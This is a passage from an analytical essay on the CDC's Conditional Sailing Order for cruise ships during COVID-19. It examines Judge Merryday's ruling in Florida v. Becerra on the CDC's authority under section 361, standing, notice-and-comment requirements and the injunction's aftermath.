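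Misrahi reports that cruise companies in Florida kept following the CDC's rules voluntarily after the injunction. Ships operating there without the rules would have allowed a comparison with ships elsewhere, where the rules stayed compulsory, but there was no such group. The companies' choice suggests that they thought the precautions worthwhile, or at least good for business.

European evidence is mixed. *Re-Starting the Cruise Sector during the COVID-19 Pandemic in Greece* (Anagnostopoulos, Kourentis and colleagues, 2022) reports 29 cases at one island port between May and December 2021, when 23 ships made 118 calls with 119,930 passengers. This is about one case for every 4,100 passengers, although the port's count may miss infections that ships discovered later in the voyage.

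*Extensive Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Delta Variant among Vaccinated Persons* describes a much worse result, an outbreak on a seven-day Dutch river cruise. Passengers had to show proof of vaccination, recent infection or a negative test, and the crew had all tested negative before departure. But two passengers had stayed aboard from the previous cruise, and nobody tested them or asked about symptoms. The day before departure, the company had learned that another passenger from that cruise was infected.

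Later research does not fill the gap in the American evidence. *Interventional Study of Nonpharmaceutical Measures to Prevent COVID-19 Aboard Cruise Ships* (2024) compared two ships that did not require passengers to wear masks or keep their distance with nine that did. All 11 ships carried vaccinated people and took the same other precautions, so the study could test the effect of masks and distancing but not of all the measures together. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can ship travel contain COVID-19 outbreak after re-opening*, used outbreaks on cruise ships and warships to predict how well vaccines would work with and without other measures. Neither study compared ships under the CDC's permit system with similar ships outside it.

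The Omicron variant arrived while the permit system was still in force outside Florida. Willebrand and colleagues note that on 30 December 2021 the CDC advised people to avoid cruises even if they were vaccinated. The agency evidently did not think its own conditions made cruising safe enough during that wave. It still let the compulsory rules expire about two weeks later, as it had planned since October.

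## Florida v. Becerra: did the CDC have the power?

Florida sued the health secretary, Xavier Becerra, arguing that the Conditional Sailing Order went beyond the powers that Congress gave the CDC in section 361. On 18 June 2021, Steven Merryday, a federal judge in Tampa, granted the state a preliminary injunction in *Florida v. Becerra* (2021), a 124-page opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. He found the state "highly likely" to win on that point but did not make a final decision.

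His argument about the CDC's authority runs as follows:

1. The second sentence of section 361(a), which lists measures such as inspection and fumigation, limits the broad first sentence.
2. Federal quarantine has historically meant short measures against particular ships, people or goods, and the CDC had never before halted a whole industry for so long.
3. The CDC's regulations let it hold a particular ship only until that ship has completed specified health measures.
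4. Congress must speak clearly if it wants an agency to make decisions of great economic or political importance, and section 361 is not clear enough.
5. If section 361 did mean what the CDC claimed, it would probably be an unconstitutional transfer of lawmaking power.

Florida did not need all five. Merryday's reading of the two sentences was enough on its own to decide the question of authority, and he offered the constitutional argument in case that reading was wrong. The government answered him at two hearings, in its briefs, and in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Time-Sensitive Motion for Stay Pending Appeal and Administrative Stay* (2021), which asked an appeals court to suspend the injunction.

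### How the two sentences of section 361(a) fit together

The statute's first sentence lets officials make and enforce the regulations they judge necessary to stop diseases from crossing borders. The CDC argued that Congress had left the choice of measures to health experts and that the second sentence did not narrow that choice. Merryday held that the second sentence limits how the CDC can carry out its regulations. That sentence lists measures ranging from inspection to the destruction of infected animals and articles, and ends with "other measures", which he read to cover only measures similar to those listed.

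He relied on several canons, which are rules of thumb that judges use to interpret statutes:

- *Ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"): general words at the end of a list cover only things like those already listed. If a will leaves a nephew "my tables, chairs, beds and other property," the nephew probably does not get the house.
- *Noscitur a sociis* ("known by its companions"): neighboring words help fix the meaning of an unclear one. In a list of "bats, balls and gloves," a bat is not an animal.
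- The canon against surplusage: every word should do some work. If a permit allows parking "on Sundays and at any other time," the mention of Sundays is pointless, so a judge would look for a reading that gives it a purpose. Merryday reasoned that if the CDC could take any measure it thought necessary, Congress had no reason to list any.
- Constitutional avoidance: if a statute has two plausible readings, a judge should prefer the one that raises no constitutional doubt. A judge might read a law letting police "search vehicles" as requiring the usual legal grounds, because a power to search without them could be unconstitutional.

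A point in one of Merryday's footnotes weakens the surplusage argument. The power to destroy infected animals and articles was new in 1944, so Congress had a reason to mention destruction even if it meant the first sentence to be broad. The CDC also pointed to the subsections of section 361 that let officials detain people, a more drastic step than fumigating a hold. Merryday replied that those subsections mostly restrict detention, for example by generally confining it to people arriving from abroad.

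Merryday was inconsistent about whether officials must find an infection before they act. He first observed that the words "found to be so infected or contaminated" apply only to destruction, so officials can inspect or fumigate without such a finding. Twelve pages later he concluded that section 361(a) allows the CDC to regulate only an infected or infecting item. His first reading fits the grammar better and makes more sense, since officials inspect things to learn whether they are infected. The long dispute over whether a cruise ship is an "article" mattered little. The CDC said it was, and Merryday cited a dictionary to show it was not, but by his own account the word matters only for destruction, and nobody had proposed to destroy a ship.

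Even if the list limits the CDC, a court must still decide which measures are similar enough to those listed. The Department of Justice described testing, isolation, quarantine and reporting as conventional disease control. Merryday accepted that a few of the order's requirements, such as reporting illness and sanitizing parts of the ship, resembled the listed measures. Testing a crew for a virus is also close to inspection. The list less easily covers a rule that a ship may not carry paying passengers until it has signed agreements with hospitals and completed a trial voyage.

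Lower courts had already split over the two sentences in lawsuits about the CDC's eviction moratorium. Merryday acknowledged that none of the earlier decisions concerned a ship, an aircraft or another carrier. The government stressed this difference, arguing that ships in international waters, unlike landlord-tenant relations, are a traditional federal responsibility. Two months after Merryday's ruling, the Supreme Court adopted a narrow reading of the sentences in one of the eviction moratorium cases.

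### What earlier quarantines looked like

The CDC told the court that the federal government had fought contagious disease since 1796. Merryday found that the 1796 law only let the president direct federal officers to help enforce state quarantines. States ran quarantine for most of the following century. Congress first gave the federal government quarantine powers of its own in 1878, but barred federal officers from interfering with state rules.

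Over the next decades the federal government took over the quarantine stations outside ports, the last from New York in 1921. An arriving ship anchored at the station and took an inspector aboard. If the inspector found disease, or the ship had come from a port with a serious outbreak, officials might hold it for the disease's incubation period, typically 5 to 20 days. The federal role shrank once vaccines and other medical advances had made quarantine less important. The country had 55 stations in 1967, seven in 1995 and 20 after the SARS epidemic of 2003.

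The CDC had conceded that the 1944 act "consolidates and codifies" earlier practice. Merryday reasoned that if Congress had only codified what quarantine officers already did, it had codified short and specific measures. He wrote that the CDC had never held a ship for more than 15 months, never detained a fleet nationwide, and never attached such burdensome conditions to free pratique. The closest precedent the CDC's lawyers offered was a ban on baby turtles with shells less than four inches wide.

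This history supports Merryday more on duration than on breadth. During the cholera scare of 1892, the Surgeon General declared a 20-day quarantine for all ships carrying immigrants from any foreign port, whether or not anyone aboard was sick, although he invoked state laws to impose it. The turtle ban also covered a whole category nationwide. Neither measure came close to stopping a multibillion-dollar industry, but both show that officials did not always act on one ship or one cargo at a time. Officials also seldom need such a power, so a lack of precedent is weak evidence that they don't have it.

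Merryday's figure of 15 months makes the order under review look about twice as long as it was. The Conditional Sailing Order had been in force for less than eight months when he ruled. He reached 15 by adding the No Sail Order, which Florida had not challenged, and by attributing the whole period to the CDC, although the companies had stopped sailing first. Adding the two orders together is partly justified, because the second continued the first one's ban on paying passengers.

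### What the regulations allow

An agency cannot give itself more power by regulation than Congress gave it by statute. Merryday's reading of section 361 had therefore already undercut the regulations, but he examined them as well.

The CDC relied most on section 71.31(b). Its first sentence lets the director detain a ship "until the completion of the measures outlined in this part." Its second lets the director issue controlled free pratique, the conditional permission to enter a port and operate, and stipulate "what measures are to be met." Merryday read both as temporary powers for completing health measures found elsewhere in the same part of the regulations. Officials could, for example, hold a ship while workers disinfected its cargo or exterminated its rats. But the regulations do not mention trial voyages, sailing certificates or housing agreements, so in his view the CDC could not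 keep a ship waiting for those.

This reading fits the text poorly. The phrase about measures "outlined in this part" is in the sentence on detention, but Merryday also applied it to the sentence on free pratique. The same part of the regulations includes section 71.32(b), which permits "other related measures" that the director considers necessary. Merryday answered that a "related" measure must resemble detention, disinfection or fumigation, which is plausible but still allows measures that the regulation does not name.

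Merryday's argument about the word "arriving" was stronger. The CDC's lawyers conceded that sections 71.31 and 71.32 apply only to arriving ships, yet the order restricted ships that had been sitting in American ports for months. The lawyers said these ships would be arriving once they had gone out and come back. Merryday called this circular, because the order stopped them from going out with passengers. The CDC did have a practical reason to act early, because it would make little sense to let a ship leave Miami with thousands of passengers and decide a week later whether they could land. That is a good reason for Congress or the CDC to write a rule about departures, but the CDC was relying on two rules that applied only to arrivals.

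The lawyers then argued that section 70.2, on the spread of disease between states, could supply any missing authority. Merryday found no broader power there, since the section lists much the same measures as section 361 and adds the required finding about state measures. The CDC had also said at the second hearing that it claimed more authority over ships arriving from abroad than over domestic travel.

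### Clear words for a large power

Merryday also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for measures of great economic or political significance. Similarly, a shop assistant told to "keep the shelves tidy" may throw out a damaged box but would want clearer instructions before closing the shop. He relied mainly on *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco without a clear grant of power from Congress, partly because of the industry's size.

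He argued that the cruise restrictions were just as significant, citing the CDC's acknowledgment that the order would be a "major rule" if it counted as a rule. That label applies to any rule likely to affect the economy by more than $100 million, a threshold many routine regulations pass. The better evidence was that the order kept nearly an entire industry from its ordinary business across the country.

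The CDC replied that Congress often gives health agencies flexible powers because it cannot foresee every disease. Its lawyer told the judge that "Congress knows how to legislate broadly and how to do so narrowly," and that here it had legislated broadly. The argument is stronger for ships than for most businesses because Congress wrote quarantine law with ships from abroad in mind. The CDC was therefore not entering a new field, as the FDA had when it tried to regulate tobacco. But under the doctrine, the size of a power matters as well as its subject, and section 361 does not mention closing an industry.

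### The search for an outer limit

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand over lawmaking power without a standard to guide its use. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has applied the doctrine by asking whether a statute contains an "intelligible principle." The test is lenient, and the Court has struck down federal statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

At hearings in May and June 2021, Merryday asked the CDC's lawyers what the agency could not do under section 361. They named only two conditions, that the CDC find a risk of the disease spreading between states or countries and that it find its measures necessary. They said that in an emergency the CDC could shut down the airlines indefinitely, and could even shut down transportation in general, subject to a legal challenge that the decision was arbitrary. When Merryday asked how much risk the agency had to tolerate,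 a lawyer answered that its "legal authority goes all the way to getting transmission to zero," even though zero was impossible in practice.

Merryday called this a "breathtaking, unprecedented, and acutely and singularly authoritarian claim." He asked whether the CDC director could have banned sexual intercourse to stop syphilis. He said that even a tax law directing the Internal Revenue Service to collect whatever rate it found fair and necessary would give more guidance than section 361 as the CDC read it. He concluded that if the CDC's reading was right, the section probably failed the intelligible-principle test.

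This was the weakest part of his opinion under existing precedent. The Department of Justice listed delegations that the Supreme Court had upheld, including powers to regulate in the "public interest," to set "fair and equitable" prices, and to set air-quality standards that "protect the public health." A power to take the measures necessary to stop disease from crossing borders is at least as specific as those. The department added that the nondelegation doctrine has less force in foreign affairs, and that every ship at issue was foreign-flagged and stopped at foreign ports.

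Merryday also predicted that the Supreme Court would soon impose a stricter test. He based the prediction on Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019) and on signs that other justices agreed with it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), the Court still applied the intelligible-principle test and upheld the program that subsidizes telephone and internet service.

The exchanges at the hearings nevertheless hurt the CDC, because they made its reading of the statute look extreme. Its lawyers could have defended a middle position, such as that section 361 covers ships and aircraft coming from abroad but not shops, schools or private homes. Judge Merryday would then have had an alternative to reading the statute as allowing only measures like fumigation or as allowing everything. The appeal motion came closer to such a position by stressing foreign ports and international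 waters, but Merryday had already ruled.

### Were the ships detained?

Merryday repeatedly described the Conditional Sailing Order as a detention. The CDC's regulations define detention as temporarily holding a person, ship or other carrier in a place and for a period that the director chooses. The CDC did not hold the ships in that sense. Aimee Treffiletti, the head of its maritime unit, told the court that companies unwilling to follow the order could take their ships out of US waters, and that any ships that stayed could move around. Many companies had already left under the No Sail Order.

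Misrahi, a CDC lawyer, wrote the fullest criticism of the ruling. The article is well informed but not neutral, since Misrahi was defending the agency's legal position and thanked the maritime unit for its efforts. Misrahi argues that Merryday wrongly equated controlled free pratique with detention, even though ships could leave and did.

The government exaggerated in the opposite direction when it told the appeals court that the ships "have been and remain free to sail." They could not carry paying passengers without a certificate. Even a ship with only crew aboard needed permission to operate in US waters, and the CDC's *Technical Instructions for Mitigation of COVID-19 Among Cruise Ship Crew* (2020) set conditions for getting it. The CDC left owners in control of their ships but was in effect withholding a license to use them for the business they were built for.

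The mistake most weakens Merryday's historical comparison. He measured the order against the old practice of holding ships no longer than an incubation period, but that practice limited how long officials could physically keep a ship, so it is less relevant to a ship that may leave whenever its owner likes. His conclusion about the regulations does not depend on the label, because he held that the order exceeded them "[w]hether a detention or a conditioned pratique."

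Misrahi also proposes that the CDC amend section 71.31(b) to make clear that the agency can deny free pratique to ships that are free to go elsewhere, which suggests that the existing text was less clear than the government claimed. Any such rule would have to comply with the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among members of the World Health Organization. Misrahi notes that the regulations generally forbid countries to refuse free pratique on health grounds, with exceptions that include science-based measures that restrict travel no more than reasonable alternatives would.

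### A laboratory or a desktop printer?

The first item on Merryday's list of unauthorized requirements was the duty to "build an onboard laboratory," his description of the printer-sized testing unit that companies had to buy. The order required "onboard diagnostic testing capabilities," as quoted in Cruise Industry News' *CDC Drops No Sail Order For Framework For Conditional Sailing Order* (2020). Treffiletti told the court that the testing unit fitted into a ship's existing medical center and did not need a professional to run it. By 5 July 2021, 59 of the 65 ships under the order had one.

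But Merryday may have taken the idea from the CDC. In a chart titled *Framework for Conditional Sailing Order*, the agency called the first phase "Mass testing and lab capacity building." Precision Vaccinations' *Cruise Ship Reopening Framework Issued* also reported that companies would "build the laboratory capacity" for testing while protecting their crews. Treffiletti signed the statement about the printer on 6 July, more than two weeks after the ruling.

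The same statement disputed Merryday's claim that ships had to "revamp" their ventilation. Companies had to make sure that existing equipment such as toilet exhaust fans worked, and that air flowed into medical centers and isolation cabins instead of out of them.

These details matter legally because a quick virus test is easy to call "inspection," while building a laboratory is not. An accurate description would have removed two of Merryday's examples of overreach. A third was also doubtful, since the vaccination thresholds he listed were an optional way to avoid a trial voyage. But the trial voyages, the agreements with ports and hospitals, and the limits on voyages after certification would have remained, and those are the parts that least resemble anything in section 361.

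### Did Congress approve the order in the Alaska Tourism Restoration Act?

The waiver for Alaska cruises, which Congress passed while the case was pending, mentioned the CDC's certificates by name. To qualify under the *Alaska Tourism Restoration Act* (2021), a ship had to be on a list in the act, hold a conditional sailing certificate, and operate in line with it. Both houses passed the bill on 20 May 2021, and the president signed it four days later.

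The CDC argued that Congress had ratified the Conditional Sailing Order by passing the act. Congress can approve an agency's action after the fact, even if the agency had no authority when it acted. The Department of Justice reasoned that the exemption would be worthless if the CDC could not lawfully issue certificates, because no ship would qualify. It also pointed out that the act required ships to follow CDC guidance issued after it became law, which suggests that Congress expected the agency to keep revising its rules.

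Merryday replied that ratification must be explicit. He thought Congress had mentioned the certificate only as a convenient way to identify which ships got the exemption, and he found nothing in the act's roughly three pages to show that members had considered the CDC's broad reading of section 361. He added that Congress could not ratify an interpretation that violated the Constitution.

Misrahi finds this puzzling because the act already listed the eligible ships by name, so Congress did not need the certificate to identify them. Misrahi concludes that Congress must have meant the reference to certificates as ratification, and that Merryday ignored the canon against surplusage that he had applied to section 361.

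This answers Merryday's explanation well, but it does not establish ratification. The certificate was useful even with the ships named, because it kept a listed ship from sailing until the ship met the CDC's health conditions. But Congress could impose that requirement by assuming the order was valid, without deciding whether it was. The politics also make deliberate approval unlikely. Senator Lisa Murkowski's office, in *Alaska Tourism Restoration Act Signed Into Law* (2021), presented the law as a "temporary fix" for the rule on foreign ships. Senator Dan Sullivan, who backed the law, had tried to revoke the Conditional Sailing Order only a month earlier.

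A different clause of the act helps the CDC more. The exemption for round trips would not apply if the CDC ordered the ships to suspend operations under section 361. Congress therefore assumed that section 361 could support such an order. Merryday quoted the clause but treated it, too, as a description of the ships. What Congress assumed in 2021 is only modest evidence of what Congress meant in 1944, but it weakens the claim that nobody in Congress thought the CDC had this kind of power.

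### The statute the CDC left unused

The CDC might have had a stronger basis in section 366 of the same act, which deals with bills of health. These are documents in which an official at a foreign port describes a ship's sanitary history and condition before it leaves for the United States. Misrahi points out that section 366 authorizes regulations for "securing the best sanitary condition" of ships, cargoes, passengers and crews. A ship must follow those regulations before departure, during the voyage and on arrival, and may not land passengers until a quarantine officer certifies that it has complied.

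Section 366 avoids several of Merryday's objections because it expressly mentions passengers and crews, covers the voyage as well as the arrival, and already includes a certificate. However, it applies only to ships coming from foreign ports. The CDC had also excused ships from carrying bills of health since at least 1956, so it would have had to change its regulations first.

Misrahi also suggests that Congress could let the CDC issue emergency directives to cruise companies, as the Transportation Security Administration does for airlines. Some of that agency's emergency rules lapse after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies them. Misrahi, a lawyer who defends both the No Sail Order and the Conditional Sailing Order, writes that a similar law would have given them a clearer legal basis, which is a significant concession about the law at the time.

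### Would the same reasoning have stopped the No Sail Order?

No court ruled on the No Sail Order, although some coverage suggested otherwise. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy headlined its report *CDC No-Sail Order Likely Exceeds the CDC's Statutory Powers* (2021), but the excerpts it quoted show that the ruling was about the Conditional Sailing Order. To see how far Merryday's reasoning reaches, one has to apply it to the March 2020 order, a 30-day halt that imposed a short list of duties and excluded companies that had already stopped.

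His reading of section 361(a) would apply in full to the March order. If the CDC may use only measures that resemble inspection or fumigation, a ban on voyages is unlawful from its first day. The March order arguably fits that list less well than the Conditional Sailing Order did, because it mainly stopped ships, while the later order let them sail once they had completed health measures. If officials may regulate only infected items, they also could not stop ships with no known cases. The nondelegation argument would also apply, since it concerns what the statute permits, not how long an agency uses it.

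The arguments from history and the regulations depend partly on how long an order lasts. The March order's 30 days exceeded the 5 to 20 days for which officials once held ships, but not drastically, and Merryday accepted that the CDC may temporarily detain a ship and attach conditions to free pratique. His objection to regulating moored ships would also have had less force in March 2020, when many ships were still arriving with passengers aboard, though it would have applied to ships already empty and in port. The March order covered the whole industry, which he considered unprecedented in itself, but its immediate economic effect was small because most companies were already idle. That would have made it harder to present as a major question, although the CDC was claiming just as much power.

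The March order required nothing like the laboratories, trial voyages and certificates that Merryday complained about. The CDC began to require similar things in April, when it first asked for response plans. By the last extension, in September, the halt had lasted more than six months and the CDC was regulating details of crew life. The extensions had one legal advantage over the March order, because they also relied on free pratique. But each extension made the order look less like a traditional quarantine and more like the scheme that Merryday blocked.

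A judge who fully adopted Merryday's reading of the statute would therefore have had to find even the first 30 days unlawful. In March 2020, however, a judge would more likely have given more weight to past practice and upheld them as a brief quarantine of a class of ships with several known outbreaks, without accepting that the CDC may do whatever it finds necessary. Merryday himself wrote that the danger behind the no-sail orders had been "qualitatively and quantitatively different" from the danger in June 2021. He was weighing the public interest, not the CDC's authority, but a judge deciding whether to block an order in an emergency has to consider both. The same order would be harder to defend now that the Supreme Court has read section 361 narrowly.

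## Florida v. Becerra: standing, procedure and the effect of the injunction

The Conditional Sailing Order regulated cruise companies, none of which joined Florida's lawsuit, so Merryday had to decide whether a state could challenge an order that did not apply to it. To get a preliminary injunction, Florida also had to show that it would probably win on at least one claim, that it faced harm that money could not repair later, and that blocking the order would serve the public interest. Merryday ruled for the state on every point, but he relied partly on an optimistic view of the pandemic that soon became outdated as the Delta variant spread.

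### How a state could sue over rules for cruise ships

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could relieve. A state cannot sue just to press the claims of residents who have lost money, so Florida pointed to its own finances. It had paid about $20 million in unemployment benefits to former cruise workers since the pandemic began. Its ports, which are legally subdivisions of the state, had lost revenue, and the state expected to lose about $82 million a year in sales tax while cruises were suspended. It also warned that cruise lines might leave for good, as some had threatened.

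The CDC argued that a fall in general tax revenue does not give a state standing. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida found that Florida had traced its lost taxes to one industry, and that the unemployment payments and port losses were injuries to the state itself. The CDC also called the future losses conjecture, because ships might sail by mid-summer. Judge Merryday doubted that date because companies had waited so long for instructions. In March 2021, Senator Murkowski had asked the CDC director for a schedule for the next phase, and the director said she could not give one because other agencies were involved in the decision.

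The $20 million is a poor measure of what the Conditional Sailing Order cost Florida, because it includes months when the No Sail Order and the companies' own suspension kept ships in port. But the amount hardly matters for standing. Merryday quoted an appeals court precedent under which an "identifiable trifle" is enough, and Florida only had to show that the Conditional Sailing Order was adding to its losses.

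The U.S. Department of Justice made a stronger objection on appeal. It argued that Florida had assumed, without evidence, that cruise lines would earn more without the CDC's health rules, when passengers might prefer ships that followed them. This is a good point about testing and masks, which customers may value, but it is less convincing about the certificates, because a ship without one could not earn anything from paying passengers.

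Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a plaintiff must also have an interest that the relevant statute arguably protects or regulates. The CDC argued that section 361 protects health, not state budgets. Merryday replied that quarantine measures inevitably affect a state's economy, and that the CDC's regulations require it to consider state health measures before it acts on the spread of disease between states. He added that Florida did not need to pass this test to argue that the CDC had exceeded its powers.

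On this reasoning, a state that depends heavily on an industry can challenge a federal shutdown of it even if every company complies. Alaska and Texas asked to join the case, and the CDC opposed their requests, arguing that they lacked standing. Merryday had not ruled on the requests when he issued the injunction.

### Why the request for information was not enough

The APA requires agencies to publish a proposal and answer comments before issuing a rule, which sets general policy for the future. This requirement, known as notice and comment, does not cover orders, which settle a particular matter, such as whether to grant a license. The CDC argued that free pratique is a license and that the Conditional Sailing Order merely set conditions on it.

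Merryday concluded that the conditional sailing order was "probably a rule," whatever the CDC called it. It applied to cruise ships as a class, governed future conduct and imposed new duties backed by criminal penalties. It also created the certificate requirement, whereas an ordinary licensing decision applies an existing requirement to one applicant. His reasoning is persuasive, except that he also treated the CDC's request for public comments as a sign that it knew it was making a rule. That inference could discourage agencies from asking for comments when the law doesn't require them to.

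He gave two main reasons why the July 2020 request for information did not satisfy the APA:

- The CDC had not given proper notice. It had asked how cruises might resume and had said that the answers might inform future guidance. But it had not cited the legal authority for a new rule or described anything like the permit system.
- The CDC had not answered the comments. It said it had "carefully considered" the nearly 13,000 responses, but it did not evaluate them or explain which suggestions it had rejected. It added that it based its decisions on science "and not on public opinion."

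Merryday called the CDC's dealings with the industry, the states and the public "an extended monologue." That was unfair, because the agency had sent observers to the industry's expert panel and held regular calls with companies after issuing the order. But port workers, hospitals and residents cannot take part in private calls with companies, so such calls are not a substitute for public comment.

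The Department of Justice argued that any error was harmless because Florida had never explained how another round of comments would have changed the order or got ships sailing sooner. Merryday thought comments might have prevented some of the order's defects. Both may be right, since better rules might have taken longer to write.

### Why "good cause" failed after seven months

An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause," such as an emergency. Courts have accepted good cause for aviation security rules after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and for safety rules after a series of fatal helicopter crashes. Merryday found that the CDC did not have good cause in October 2020. COVID-19 was still a serious threat, but it was no longer new, and cruises had stopped more than seven months earlier. The CDC had time to collect comments that summer, so it could have published a proposed rule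 instead.

He also argued that the order did not respond to the emergency, because letting some ships sail was riskier than keeping them all in port. This was his weakest reason, because the No Sail Order was about to expire, and without a new order ships could have sailed with no COVID-19 permit system.

The CDC could have extended the No Sail Order while it took comments on a permit system. Its director had wanted to extend the order into February 2021, but the White House overruled him. The government had therefore created part of the time pressure, and Merryday cited earlier rulings that an agency's own delay is not good cause for skipping comment. But a longer shutdown would have hurt Florida more than the lack of a comment period did.

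His strongest argument was that by June 2021 the CDC had still not begun notice and comment on the order, or on the technical instructions that kept adding to it. An emergency rule is supposed to be temporary, giving the agency time to consult the public, and nothing had prevented the CDC from doing so while the order was in force.

Merryday wrote that the CDC might have been justified in claiming good cause for the original No Sail Order, and "perhaps even in an extension." Unlike his reading of section 361, his objection to the good cause claim became stronger as the emergency went on.

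### Which reasons did the judge find inadequate?

Courts can also strike down an agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious," for example if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its evidence. Florida argued that the CDC had ignored vaccines and successful cruises abroad, and had relied on information from the start of the pandemic.

Merryday found it unclear whether Florida would win on these arguments. A court has to judge an agency's reasoning by what the agency knew at the time, and no vaccine had US authorization when the CDC acted on 30 October 2020. He found the complaint that the CDC had relied on old information "more persuasive" than the others, but noted that the agency had also cited some recent data and studies.

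He found the order arbitrary for two other reasons. One was that its requirements were vague and the CDC could change them at any time by issuing new instructions. The Department of Justice answered that changing the guidance was sensible in a fast-moving pandemic, and that Congress had expected such changes when it passed the Alaska cruise law. Most of the changes in spring 2021 also reduced the burden on companies, but companies could still face penalties under instructions the CDC had not yet written when it issued the order.

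The other reason was that the CDC had declared state and local health measures inadequate without examining any of them. It had reasoned, as it had for the No Sail Order, that no state can control ships that travel between states and countries. Merryday pointed out that the CDC could have made the same finding about a state with stricter rules than its own, but he acknowledged in a footnote that a proper explanation might not have changed the agency's decision. Treffiletti, the head of the CDC's maritime unit, later told the court that, as far as she knew, Florida had no COVID-19 rules specifically for cruise ships. She also said that Florida's ports had asked for CDC oversight. Port Everglades had urged the agency to develop standard protocols in September 2020.

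Merryday did criticize the CDC's "stale data," but in weighing the public interest, where he could consider the situation in June 2021. He also wrote that the order contained evidence that ships were dangerous but none that the CDC's measures would work. The agency's researchers published a model of such measures about six months after the order, too late for the CDC to cite it.

### Public health against economic harm

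A financial loss is usually not irreparable, because a court can award damages at the end of the case. Florida could not recover damages from the federal government, which is immune from such claims under the APA, so Merryday treated its losses as irreparable. He also rejected the CDC's argument that Florida had waited too long to sue. He reasoned that the state had relied on assurances that cruises would soon resume, and that it sued six days after the CDC published the long-awaited port instructions in April.

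He was less careful about the size of the harm. He wrote that a federal investigation had confirmed losses of more than $22 billion and 169,000 jobs in Florida, but those figures came from a projection that covered cargo and the wider effects of the pandemic. He also expected most ships to miss the summer season, which was partly right. By 8 August only four ships had resumed paid cruises from Florida, though others had certificates and were about to sail.

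On the other side, the CDC warned that lifting its rules would spread COVID-19. Merryday gave several reasons for thinking the danger modest:

- 53% of American adults were fully vaccinated, and infections were falling.
- Hotels, casinos, stadiums and airlines were operating under CDC recommendations, without a comparable permit system.
- More than 400,000 people had taken cruises abroad since July 2020, and he considered the outbreaks small and well contained.
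- Cruise companies had their own precautions and a financial interest in avoiding outbreaks.

The CDC cited modeling in which vaccinating half of the passengers from an area with moderate infection rates reduced the risk of bringing the virus aboard by only 62.8%. Merryday gave this little weight because the agency had not published the model or disclosed its methods. His objection was reasonable because Florida had no way to check the result.

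But Florida had not supplied a better estimate. Misrahi notes that the state offered no evidence from public health experts, not even from its own health department or surgeon general. Its case was entirely economic. Merryday could read vaccination figures himself, but Florida gave him no expert evidence on how the virus would spread on partly vaccinated ships, even though the state had to show that an injunction would serve the public interest.

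In June, Merryday had described deaths as "asymptotically approaching zero," but cases soon surged. Another federal judge in Florida, Kathleen Williams (2021), recorded in *Norwegian Cruise Line Holdings Ltd et al v. Rivkees, M.D* that new cases nationwide had risen from 8,420 on 21 June to 124,928 on 6 August. Florida reported 23,903 cases on 7 August, its highest daily count of the pandemic. Merryday could not have known this would happen, but he could have given more weight to the risk that the decline would reverse, as it had before.

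The forecast may not have affected the result. Merryday also held that the public has no interest in continuing unlawful government action, so once he found the order probably unlawful, much of the balance already favored Florida. In July, when the CDC asked him to suspend the injunction and warned about the Delta variant, he answered that the case was about "the use and misuse of governmental power," not about which precautions would help.

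### From the ruling to the appeals court's reversal

The injunction of 18 June barred the CDC from enforcing the Conditional Sailing Order and its instructions against ships arriving in, within or leaving a Florida port. Ships elsewhere still had to comply. Judge Merryday delayed the injunction's effect until 18 July, when the sailing order would become a nonbinding recommendation in Florida.

Merryday also gave the CDC until 2 July to propose a narrower injunction that would keep whatever rules fell within its authority. The agency would have had to support the proposal with current evidence and disclose the methods, the raw data and the scientists' names. It did not propose one. A narrower injunction might have preserved some requirements in Florida, such as illness reports and sanitation, which he had accepted as similar to the measures in section 361. But proposing one would have meant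 working within his reading of the statute, which the CDC wanted to overturn.

The CDC appealed on 6 July and asked Merryday for a stay, which would suspend the injunction during the appeal. He refused the next day, and the government took the request to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida. On 17 July, hours before the injunction was due to take effect, a three-judge panel granted the stay. One judge dissented, and the court said opinions would follow.

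On 23 July the court withdrew the stay on its own initiative. It issued no opinion and stated only that the CDC had not shown that it was entitled to a stay. Misrahi cites criticism by Larry Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, that the reversal lacked transparency. Nobody outside the court could tell whether the judges doubted the CDC's authority, its evidence of harm or something else, so the reversal is weak evidence of how they would have decided the appeal.

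### The CDC's letter and Florida's contempt motion

The CDC wrote to the cruise companies the same day to say that its rules were now recommendations for ships in Florida, but that it would run them as a voluntary program. It asked each company to say by the close of business on 26 July whether it would follow all of them. The CDC's website would list ships that declined as "gray," a new category in its color code, meaning that the agency could not confirm that their precautions met its standards. The CDC also reminded companies that the injunction did not affect its separate powers to inspect ships and require illness reports.

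Florida responded on 24 July with an emergency motion to hold the CDC in contempt, the sanction for disobeying a court order. The state accused the agency of coercing companies and threatening new enforcement. The CDC replied that nothing in the injunction stopped companies from following its advice. Merryday put off a decision, reasoning that the violation Florida feared had not happened and might never. Florida could come back with evidence if the CDC punished or harassed a company that opted out.

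Florida had some reason for concern, because the CDC had given companies one working day to accept a long set of rules in full, and a gray label could put off customers. But the label was accurate, and Merryday had expressly left the CDC free to make recommendations. Telling passengers which ships follow them is different from stopping the other ships from sailing.

### Why every operator kept following the rules

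By the Monday deadline, every operator with ships sailing from Florida had told the CDC that it would keep following the Conditional Sailing Order. The gray label probably influenced them, because a company that opted out alone would have looked less safe than its competitors. In a CDC survey that autumn, most of the 11 cruise respondents did not find the color-code website useful for communicating about COVID-19. They may have thought passengers ignored it, or they may have disliked the publicity.

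The Delta wave made opting out less attractive. According to Treffiletti, cruise companies had already told the CDC that a large outbreak on one ship could endanger the whole industry's restart. Their customers were nervous too. In a May 2021 poll that Norwegian submitted to the court, only half of respondents were confident that the industry could reopen safely. In another poll, 80% preferred to sail on a ship that required vaccination.

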